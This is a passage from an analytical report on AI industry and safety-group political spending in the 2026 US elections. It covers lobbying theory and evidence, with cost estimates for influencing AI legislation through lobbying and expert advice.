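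Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The share depends on which seats count as contested. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, in her primary runoff and the general election. That is more than 5% of all AI super PAC spending, so Sledge probably classed South Carolina as safe or missed some late advertising. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

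| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result for the supported side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Graham (R) | lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | lost in November |
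| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | won |

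Every supported candidate who lost in these races was a Republican, whichever AI camp paid for the advertisements. The national swing to the Democrats explains that better than anything the two networks did, so it is hard to tell from the results whether AI money helped its candidates a little, had no effect or hurt them.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races with a known result the day after the election. The side backed by the crypto and AI industries lost nine of them, and $74.7 million went to the losing side against $28.3 million to the winning side. These combined totals need care, because more than $64 million of the losing money was spent on Ohio, which was a crypto campaign. Outside Ohio, less than $11 million went to losers. White reports that the groups were undefeated in safe seats, but their candidates were going to win those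 anyway.

The federal totals leave out state races, which matter most for the existing AI laws. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Meta paid for super PACs in Texas and California, Google and Meta both backed another that focuses on California's legislature, and Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Groups report this spending to separate state agencies, so there is no single total to compare with the $79 million. That gap matters because a few hundred thousand dollars is a much larger threat to a state legislator than to a senator.

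### Did legislators take the warning?

Most of the evidence that this spending deters legislators is about what the groups intended. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would probably have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Consistent with this, Leading the Future attacked Bores, who had become the public face of the RAISE Act, but not Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored it. Bores said the donors had set out to make people afraid of opposing them.

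Whether the spending frightened any legislators is much harder to establish. A legislator who quietly decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record, so a successful threat can look the same as no threat. A month after Bores lost, two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, and by September senators were drafting a bill of their own, so the defeat evidently did not scare Congress away from the subject. But both proposals would override state laws, which is what Leading the Future wanted. The White House had already asked Congress for that in the spring, so the network's advertisements may have had nothing to do with those provisions.

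Some politicians ran against the industry's money and won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He then criticised AI super PACs and technology billionaires in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He plans to keep working on AI in the Senate. His win shows that a Republican could defy his party's president on AI and survive, but pressure from the White House is different from $8 million of hostile advertising. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before the election and won a Senate seat. After winning the New York primary, Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

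Public opinion had also moved. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan reported. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes how Democrats tested the issue in late October with a $4 million advertising campaign about AI against Republican incumbents in four House districts. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported that the party was preparing to campaign on AI again. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says opposition to data centres contributed to several Democratic victories. Much of this anger is about electricity bills, land and jobs rather than the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws cover, so a legislator could oppose a local data centre and still expect to gain no votes by supporting third-party audits.

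The industry's donors seem to have lost confidence. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, a technology investor whose firm had given it $500,000, said Conway regretted the gift. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that wealthy AI donors were holding back because their support might hurt candidates more than it helped them. Altman and the donors had reasons to distance themselves from an unpopular campaign, so their remarks are better evidence about the network's future budget than about its past effect. The network finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

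Backlash weakens a threat to spend against a candidate. Chamon and Kaplan assume in their formula that a dollar for a candidate's opponent always loses the candidate votes. If voters find out who paid and dislike the payer, the dollar may do her no harm or even help her, so she has no reason to give way. Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2025), in *Sleeping with the enemy?*, found something similar with foreign governments that lobby Congress. When international events made ties to a country politically damaging, politicians with strong connections to it lost local campaign contributions and became less willing than others to praise it in speeches. These politicians were responding to constituents, so the same could happen with an unpopular industry, although having ties to a lobbying client is a closer connection than being named in a super PAC's advertisement.

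Groups can avoid much of this by leaving AI out of their advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It did not mention AI explicitly, and Gober won the nomination. The threat is probably strongest in races like his, where few voters hear who is paying, unlike in New York's 12th district, where voters learned this from national coverage.

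Safety-funded groups have also begun spending money to warn legislators. By mid-October the Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, so accepting the industry's help now carries a risk. Public First gave another $3 million that month to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. Legislators who expect such support have less reason to fear the money the industry holds in reserve.

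## What lobbying buys and what it costs

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. AI super PACs spent less, $79 million, over the whole 2025–26 election cycle. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show that lobbying changes what legislators do, and they disagree about how it works.

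### Three accounts of how lobbying works

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, compare three accounts, which differ mainly in which legislators they expect lobbyists to visit.

In the exchange account, groups trade campaign money for votes. If so, a group should approach undecided legislators, because its allies would vote its way for nothing. But no court will enforce such a deal, so each side has to trust the other. The prices also look too low. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimates that farm groups won votes by giving legislators only $180 more for the 1985 farm bill and $130 more for the 1990 bill. If votes were that cheap, far more groups would buy them.

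In the persuasion account, lobbyists know things that legislators don't, such as how voters feel about a bill or what it would do, but legislators have to allow for lobbyists' motive to mislead them. If this account is right, lobbyists would again focus on undecided legislators, and on allies the other side might win over. But legislators already hear from party whips, committee staff, colleagues and their own pollsters, so a lobbyist's opinion may add little.

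Hall and Deardorff prefer a third account, which they call legislative subsidy. A legislator supports more causes than her staff have time for. A lobbyist who specialises in one of them can supply research, write amendments and speeches, and count likely votes. This help lets the legislator get more done on the issue without changing her opinions.

| | Exchange | Persuasion | Legislative subsidy |
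|---|---|---|---|
| What the lobbyist offers | campaign money | information that changes minds | research, drafting and vote counts |
| Whom the lobbyist visits most | undecided legislators | undecided legislators and wavering allies | the strongest allies, especially committee leaders |
| What changes | the legislator's vote | the legislator's opinion | the amount of work on the bill |

A lobbyist's choice of ally matters because legislators' staff can use the time a lobbyist saves them to work on other issues. Suppose a legislator's staff have 400 hours a month and spend 40 of them on AI, and a lobbyist does 20 hours of work that they would have done anyway. If they divide the freed hours as they divide the rest of their time, they will spend two on AI and 18 on other issues. A legislator whose staff spend half their time on AI would put ten of the 20 hours into it, so helping her would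 produce five times as much extra work on AI.

The lobbyist can do better by tying the help to the legislator's own effort, for example by working with an aide on an amendment. If the lobbyist matches each hour the staff spend on AI, the staff's 40 hours become 80 hours of combined work, even if they spend no more time on it. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant.

Lobbyists spend most of their time on allies, as the subsidy account predicts. The account also explains why legislators make time for nonprofits that have no campaign money to offer. The three advocacy organisations listed as the source of California's SB 53 gave this kind of help when they supplied a willing senator with a bill. But the fact that lobbyists visit allies doesn't show that the visits change the law. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though they think this is fairly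 uncommon. Many researchers still use the exchange account. Serlin and You (2026) point out that it dominates theories of trade policy despite a large body of evidence that lobbying works differently.

### Donors get more senior meetings

Campaign money seems to help people get access to officials. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had co-sponsored the bill.

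Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns. The group called them donors in a randomly chosen third of the emails and constituents in the rest.

| Whom the group got to meet | Emails that said "constituents" | Emails that said "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
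| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Eight of 64 offices offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three of 127 for constituents. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but the numbers are small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The emails did not say that anyone had given to that member. Offices may have hoped for a future gift, or wanted to keep the money from going to an opponent. They may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

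The experiment gives little evidence of what a meeting achieves. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and some of them had never answered the meeting request. Congress never voted on the bill. An AI company or safety group with many donors among its supporters could probably use them to reach senior people, but it would still have to offer something useful in the meeting.

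### Lobbyists' briefings changed few positions

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether legislators support a bill after a lobbyist briefs them. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, working with three lobbyists on bills that mattered to the lobbyists or their employers.

In a Southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators in person on some of 16 veterans' bills. A member of the legislature's staff gave others the same information. In a Northern state, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding, and the researchers counted supportive tweets.

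| Experiment | Measure of support | No briefing | Lobbyist | Legislative staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | co-sponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Education funding, 2016 | tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| Education funding, 2017 | tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| Student aid, 2018 | tweeting | 0% | 0% | – |

The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The staffer raised support by about four percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the bills each group of legislators heard about. The information was evidently useful, but legislators trusted it more when it came from someone without a client.

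These results are stronger evidence against the persuasion account than against the subsidy account. The researchers chose the legislators at random, while a subsidising lobbyist would choose the keenest allies. They also left party leaders out of the Northern experiments, and leaders are among the people a lobbyist most needs to reach. Supportive tweets were so rare that the experiments could hardly have detected a small effect, and a one-page email is a weak substitute for months of work with a committee. Camp and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which lobbying legislative staff increased their bosses' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff out to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol.

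### The richer side wins about half the time

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They interviewed more than 300 people and collected information on over 1,200 organisations, including their budgets, lobbying expenses, campaign gifts and allies in government (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, *Does Money Buy Power?*, 2007).

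About 60% of the campaigns to change policy had failed after four years. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. When two sides opposed each other on the same issue, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. Having committee chairs or senior agency officials as allies helped somewhat more, which fits the subsidy account.

Lobbying money does not guarantee success. Telephone companies, for example, wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They hired a former White House counsel, recruited nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and faced no organised opposition. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. The repeal was then attached to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the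 next session, the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal had gone.

Lobbying money may have an effect even when it appears not to. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so a corporation with money and a charity with a good reputation won or lost together. Groups also spend more when they are in trouble, as incumbents do in elections, which can make their spending look useless. And existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy group that only keeps what it has may be getting a lot for its money.

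### A tiny effect that can still pay

Correlations like these cannot show how much an extra dollar adds. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated this by modeling the choices energy companies faced in 2007 and 2008. She traced 538 policies through 445 bills in Congress. Tracing policies instead of whole bills matters because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. A solar power tax credit, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed in the bank bailout. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, or 8.4%.

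Kang grouped the biggest spenders into four coalitions, representing coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy. In her model each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, knowing that the others may respond. The chance that the policy passes is then:

**(π + 0.00000673 × S) ÷ (1 + 0.00000673 × S + 0.000163 × O)**

π is the policy's chance without any lobbying, and S and O measure the lobbying for and against it. Kang calculates S and O by raising each coalition's spending in dollars to the power 0.2885 and adding up the results on each side. Because this power is small, returns diminish quickly, and doubling one coalition's spending increases its effect by only about 22%.

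On average, lobbying changed a policy's chances by 0.05 percentage points. When coalitions lobbied on both sides, about 20% of their combined effect cancelled out. Even without rivals, spending achieved little:

| Spending by one coalition with no rivals | Most it could add to a policy's chance (points) | Most it could take away (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | 0.40 |
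| $3 million | 0.050 | 1.19 |

Kang's summary for a general audience, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), puts the price of lowering a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points at $3 million or more for opponents, if the policy would otherwise certainly pass. Supporters who spent the same amount would gain at most a twentieth of a point, a price of at least $60 million per point.

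Companies still found lobbying worthwhile because so much money was at stake. An average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Changing a policy's chance of enactment by 0.036 percentage points was enough to cover that spending. Kang estimates that the four coalitions earned average returns of 137% to 152%, or roughly $1.40 to $1.50 in profit per dollar spent.

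The estimates depend heavily on the model. Lobbying reports give a client's total spending but do not divide it between policies, so Kang had to infer the division by assuming that companies spend sensibly. She also warns against applying the results to other subjects or periods, although the model explained the next two Congresses reasonably well. Most importantly for AI, she starts with policies that someone had already introduced, so her figures leave out any lobbying that put a policy on the agenda or kept it off.

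### Why headline returns are too high

People often estimate the return on lobbying by dividing the value of a policy by what its supporters spent. For the sugar programme, that gives over $350 for each dollar of the industry's political contributions. The policies in Kang's study were worth more than $400 billion to the major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. That comes to $2,500 for each dollar, but Kang estimates that the actual return was about $1.50 on top of each dollar spent.

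Most of the gap comes from crediting lobbyists with the whole value of a policy. Lobbying is responsible only for how much it changed the policy's chances of passing, and many policies would have passed or failed anyway. Choosing examples after the fact widens the gap, because reporters and researchers notice the tax break that passed and forget campaigns like the one against the phone tax.

Even if the average return is correct, the next dollar returns less. Kang assumes that each coalition keeps spending until its last dollar brings in one dollar, so the last dollar earns no profit and the average return of around 145% comes from the earlier ones. Her formula also implies that, at any level of spending, the next point costs about three and a half times as much as the average point so far.

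The return to an industry can also differ from the return to one company. A study of federal contractors, *Theory and Evidence on Buying Political Influence* (Cox, 2021), estimated that lobbying raised government contract spending by $8.8 billion a year, or 3.2%, but had relatively little effect on which firms won the contracts or on their revenues. Much of each firm's lobbying spending may simply match that of its rivals.

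### Why blocking costs less than passing

Supporters have to get a bill through every stage, while opponents need to stop it only once. For example, a bill with a 70% chance at each of five stages has about a 17% chance of passing all five. Making one stage certain raises that chance to 24%, while blocking the bill at one stage reduces it to zero.

Baumgartner and colleagues add that a proposal can fail because attention is scarce and nobody gets round to it, as happened to the phone tax bill in the Senate. Opponents also have an easy argument, since they can warn about unknown consequences without proposing anything themselves.

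In Kang's estimates, a given amount of spending has up to 24 times as much effect against a policy as for it. The advantage depends on how likely the policy is to pass, because opponents can't take much away from a policy that has little chance. Her formula gives these effects for $3 million:

| Chance without lobbying | Supporters add (points) | Opponents take away (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
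| 8.4% (the average policy) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Opponents therefore gain most by waiting until a bill looks likely to pass. The size of their advantage is uncertain, since the interval around the estimate for $3 million of opposition just includes zero. The advantage also disappeared when Kang used a different formula for a bill's chance of passing.

Evidence from the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 but did not enact, supports the same conclusion. Rode used prediction-market prices to estimate how the bill would change each company's value. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

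Each side in the AI dispute sometimes tries to block legislation. When a state legislature considers a new safety law, the companies that oppose it have the advantage. Once states have passed their laws, a company that wants Congress to override them has to get a bill through every stage, and safety advocates can defend the laws by stopping the bill at any one of them. Senator Cruz's attempt at preemption failed this way in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would both create federal duties and limit state ones, so either side could decide that it prefers no federal law to this one.

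### What the AI companies spend

Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier. The total probably overstates spending on AI policy itself. Clients list the issues they lobby on but report a single amount, so a contract may count as AI-related when AI is only one of several subjects.

Company totals for the second quarter of 2026 come mainly from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026):

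| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| Nvidia | less than Anthropic |

The more exact Anthropic figure and the comparison with Nvidia are from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Lobbying spending by Anthropic and OpenAI is growing fastest, from a low base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, which were already records. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

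Only part of this money went to lobbying on frontier AI laws. Anthropic's lobbyists also worked on export controls, defence procurement and health care, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, taking its models offline. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy as lobbying issues.

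Lobbying spending stayed high as Congress took up its AI bills in the summer and autumn. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the industry's rising spending that quarter to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

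Alphabet, which owns Google, had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta had 86 (Fortune, 2026). Together with Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, they had 307, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Few safety organisations could match that, but the subsidy account suggests that they may not need to, because a group that works with three committed legislators needs only enough staff to help three offices.

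Federal reports also exclude lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote the three frontier AI laws. They leave out election spending too, such as the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave Leading the Future, which is more than eight times what Meta spent on lobbying in the second quarter. Very small groups may not appear at all, because organisations have to report only when their spending passes a threshold.

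Safety groups most resemble the citizens' groups that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, which spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, while corporations spent about $1 million. The law also limits how much charities that accept tax-deductible gifts may lobby, so safety advocates often lobby through separate advocacy nonprofits.

### What a lobbyist costs

A group without its own lobbyists can hire a firm for a monthly retainer, which varies with the firm's reputation and the amount of work. As a rough guide to an ordinary client's costs, the median energy company or association in Kang's data spent $160,000 on lobbying over two years. That is about $6,700 a month, or roughly $10,000 at today's prices.

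The technology companies pay more. Google spent about $13,500 a month per lobbyist and Meta about $23,000, based on their second-quarter spending and first-quarter number of lobbyists. These averages include both salaried employees and outside lobbyists who have several clients, so a firm's actual fee could be well above or below them. A safety group could reasonably expect to pay $10,000 to $25,000 a month for an established firm.

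### One organisation's budget as a cost per point

This invented example uses Kang's estimates because they measure the chance that a particular policy becomes law. A safety organisation spends $1 million a year on influencing legislation. Its three staff cost $200,000 each, including overheads, and a lobbying firm costs $15,000 a month. The remaining $220,000 goes on research, travel, legal advice and an office. The organisation works on five provisions a year and spends $200,000 on each.

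How much that buys depends on when the organisation gets involved. In the first two rows below, it drafts a clause and finds a legislator to introduce it. The clause has an 8.4% chance of passing, the average for policies in Kang's study. In the last two rows, other people have already introduced the clause, it has a 20% chance of passing, and nobody else lobbies on it.

| What the organisation does | Effect of $200,000 (points) | Cost per point |
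|---|---|---|
| Drafts a clause that nobody else would have proposed | 8.4 | about $24,000 |
| Drafts a clause that would have had a 75% chance of appearing anyway | 2.1 | about $95,000 |
| Lobbies against a clause already in a bill | 0.11 | about $1.8 million |
| Lobbies for a clause already in a bill | 0.018 | about $11 million |

The most expensive point costs more than 450 times as much as the cheapest. The first two rows depend mostly on a guess about what other people would have done. If the clause had been 95% likely to appear anyway, the cost would rise to about $480,000 per point. The 8.4% is an average for energy policies in Congress, and a clause in a state bill with a determined sponsor could have a much better chance. If half of the organisation's drafts never found a sponsor, all the drafting costs would double.

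The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because Kang's coalitions mostly worked on long lists of policies, and a group that concentrates on a few clauses might achieve more. But the rows are not adjusted for inflation since 2008, which would raise those costs by about an eighth, and they leave out any response from the AI companies.

These are all average costs. By Kang's formula, the next point would cost about $38 million for a supporter and $6 million for an opponent. The formula also implies that the organisation would gain about 64% more points in total from lobbying on existing clauses if it spread its money over ten provisions instead of five. In practice, spreading the money more widely would stop helping at some point, because a lobbyist who knows two clauses thoroughly is more useful to a committee aide than one who knows ten slightly.

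Legislators' time may limit drafting more than money does. If an organisation's allies in the legislature were already introducing all the AI clauses they had time to defend, a second drafting lawyer would add little. The organisation would gain more by finding another legislator who wanted the work, even one with a junior committee seat.

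## What technical testimony and expert advice achieve

In Camp and colleagues' experiment, legislators responded to information from a legislative staffer but ignored the same information from a lobbyist. Expert advisers hope to earn the trust the staffer had. In randomised trials, expert advice has changed which bills legislators support and what they write into them. But those trials covered subjects with little organised opposition, whereas AI has a lot of it.

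### How expert evidence reaches legislators

The most visible way for experts to advise lawmakers is to testify at a hearing. In Congress, a committee invites witnesses, who submit written statements, speak for about five minutes each and answer members' questions. State hearings tend to be more open. In California, each side of a bill usually gets two main witnesses, and members of the public can then state their position.

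Staff briefings are private, so aides can ask basic questions that a member might not want to ask on camera. A legislature or governor can also commission a report. California's governor did so after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, and the report later influenced SB 53. Fellowship programmes place experts in congressional offices, usually for a year and at no cost to the office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress runs one for technologists.

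Experts can also comment on a bill's text before a legislator introduces it. Obernolte and Trahan made this possible in June 2026 by circulating a draft of their AI bill weeks before they introduced a narrower one. Comments are easier to accept at this stage because nobody has yet had to defend the wording in public.

Charities have a legal reason to prefer this kind of work, because technical advice that a committee requests in writing, such as a review of a clause, doesn't count towards the limits on their lobbying.

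### Who chooses the witnesses

In Congress, a committee's chair decides who testifies at its hearings. Other members of the majority can suggest names, and since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You classified 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018 to study how committees use this power.

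| Employer or group | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |

Officials and researchers used the most analytical language in their testimony, and private citizens and religious groups used the least. The difference was small, about 32 extra analytical words in a typical testimony of 1,900 words. Counting words also does not measure whether the analysis was right.

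Committees invited more researchers and officials to hearings that weren't about a particular bill, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups once there was a bill to discuss. Ban and colleagues think that chairs use the earlier hearings to learn about a subject and the later ones to find out who will support the bill and build a case for it. An expert who waits for an invitation to testify on a bill may therefore arrive after the chair has taken a position.

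Testimony can come too late to affect a committee's vote, as happened with federal preemption in 2025. On 14 May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. One of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation a week later, and the full House passed the ban the next day.

Partisan control also affects whom the House invites to testify. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, an increase of about a fifth. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections, so the president's party will not control it from January 2027. If the pattern holds, researchers should then make up a somewhat larger share of House witnesses.

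Fewer people now get to testify before Congress. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, but Congress later heard only about a fifth as many as at its peak. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) examined almost 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that the quality of the information committees obtained fell rapidly on some issues and much less on others.

Congress also lost some of its ability to find experts. Its Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies for committees and helped them judge competing scientific claims until 1995, when the new Republican majority in the House cut off its funding. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, with the others. After the closure, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities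 at those two committees fell by at least 24% relative to the rest. The same two committees received the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Because the affected group has only two committees, something else that happened to either of them in 1995 could explain part of the fall.

New issues may be an exception. In a draft paper on academic witnesses, Dye predicts that academics will make up a larger share of the experts when an issue first reaches Congress, because they study subjects before anyone knows whether those subjects will matter politically. Once an issue is established, think tanks and interest groups produce their own analyses, which legislators find easier to use. If the theory is right, academics had their best chance to influence AI law early on.

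### Whether testimony changes the law

It is hard to tell whether testimony affects what Congress enacts. The sociologist Paul Burstein found that advocacy reported in print had virtually no effect on policy change. His chapter *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014) examines hearings as a more promising place to look for an effect, because legislators ask for the information and can question the people who provide it.

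Even a strong link between helpful testimony and enactment would be hard to interpret. A committee chair who wants a bill to pass will give it a hearing and invite its supporters to testify, so the chair's backing may explain both the testimony and the bill's passage.

In *Using Ideas As My Maps*, Lerner (2017) used software to look for passages of testimony that reappeared in the text of Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation, and later applied the method to four major financial bills. Shared wording shows a closer connection than a list of witnesses does. But a witness may repeat phrases from a draft that committee staff have already written, so a match doesn't prove that the testimony influenced the law. The best evidence on whether advice works comes from trials that randomly assign who receives it.

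### A month of briefings in a state legislature

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes an experiment in a Southern state legislature, where Zelizer spent two years as an intern for a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans. He chose 16 bills on veterans' issues and 76 members of the lower house. For each member, he picked four of the bills at random and explained them in a private meeting, with a short printed report covering the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. He told members that the group had not endorsed any of the bills.

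All 76 members agreed to meet him, and he briefed 74 of them in person. Members co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on, compared with 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and members, he estimated that a briefing raised the co-sponsorship rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.4.

One bill contained a drafting error that led powerful interest groups to oppose it. Zelizer pointed out the error in his report, and the members he briefed were 17 percentage points less likely than the others to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. The estimate comes from a single bill, but it suggests that members were using the information and not just being polite to him.

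The information also spread to members who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed. By combining this trial with a repeat the following year, he estimated that an officemate's briefing had nearly 80% of the effect of a direct one. The information spread this way only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members asked their colleagues when they had to vote.

The 304 briefings on individual bills produced about 16 extra co-sponsorships. If Zelizer's time and research had cost $15,000, each co-sponsorship would have cost a little under $1,000. That is cheap, but a co-sponsorship does not make a bill law, and only six of the 16 bills reached the floor.

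The subject was also unusually favourable for a briefing. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier, so members had few other sources of information. Members considering an AI bill hear from many lobbyists, so a briefing may add less.

A trial in Brazil went further and measured what governments did. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with 2,150 municipalities and told some of their mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. In a separate experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn research results and changed their beliefs when they did. The letters were cheap, raised money and needed little more than the mayor's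 approval. A frontier AI law costs companies money and needs a majority in two chambers, so an equally persuasive study would probably have much less effect.

### Research in bills before Congress

In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe a randomised trial they ran in Congress in 2019, with 96 offices and 226 researchers, on policy for children and families. In half of the offices, staff from a service called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked aides what they needed to know, then trained researchers in those subjects, matched them with the offices and arranged meetings. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

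Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them included language about research. Offices that used the service were 23.3% more likely than the others to introduce a bill with research language. They did not introduce more bills on children and families overall, so the service seems to have changed the content of bills that members would have introduced anyway. Aides in those offices rated research as 7% more valuable for understanding issues, but no more valuable for making specific decisions or defending a position.

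These results have limits. The team that developed the service also evaluated it. "Research language" covers anything from a summary of experimental results to a request for a new study, so a bill could count without being based on evidence. The trial did not test whether any of the bills became law, or whether those that did were better laws.

The trial can still give a rough cost for one use of research in a bill. Suppose the service spends six months helping 48 offices, with these invented costs:

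| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three staff for half a year, at $200,000 a year each | $300,000 |
| 113 researchers, ten hours each at $100 an hour | $113,000 |
| Training and travel | $37,000 |
| **Total** | **$450,000** |

Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the 23.3% is a relative difference, the rate was about 58% without the service and 72% with it, which means 6.5 extra offices out of 48. If it is a difference in percentage points, there were about 11 extra offices. The cost is then:

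**$450,000 ÷ 11.2 = about $40,000 per extra office, or $450,000 ÷ 6.5 = about $69,000**

Only about one bill in 50 becomes law under its own number. At that rate, adding one percentage point to the chance that a bill with research language becomes law costs between $20,000 and $35,000. This is close to the $24,000 per point for drafting a new clause in the lobbying example, but a drafted clause could require companies to hire auditors, while a sentence asking for a study would count as a use of research.

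### What advice costs

Most experts don't charge for testifying, but somebody pays for their time. The figures in this table are rough estimates based on ordinary professional pay, except for those in the last row.

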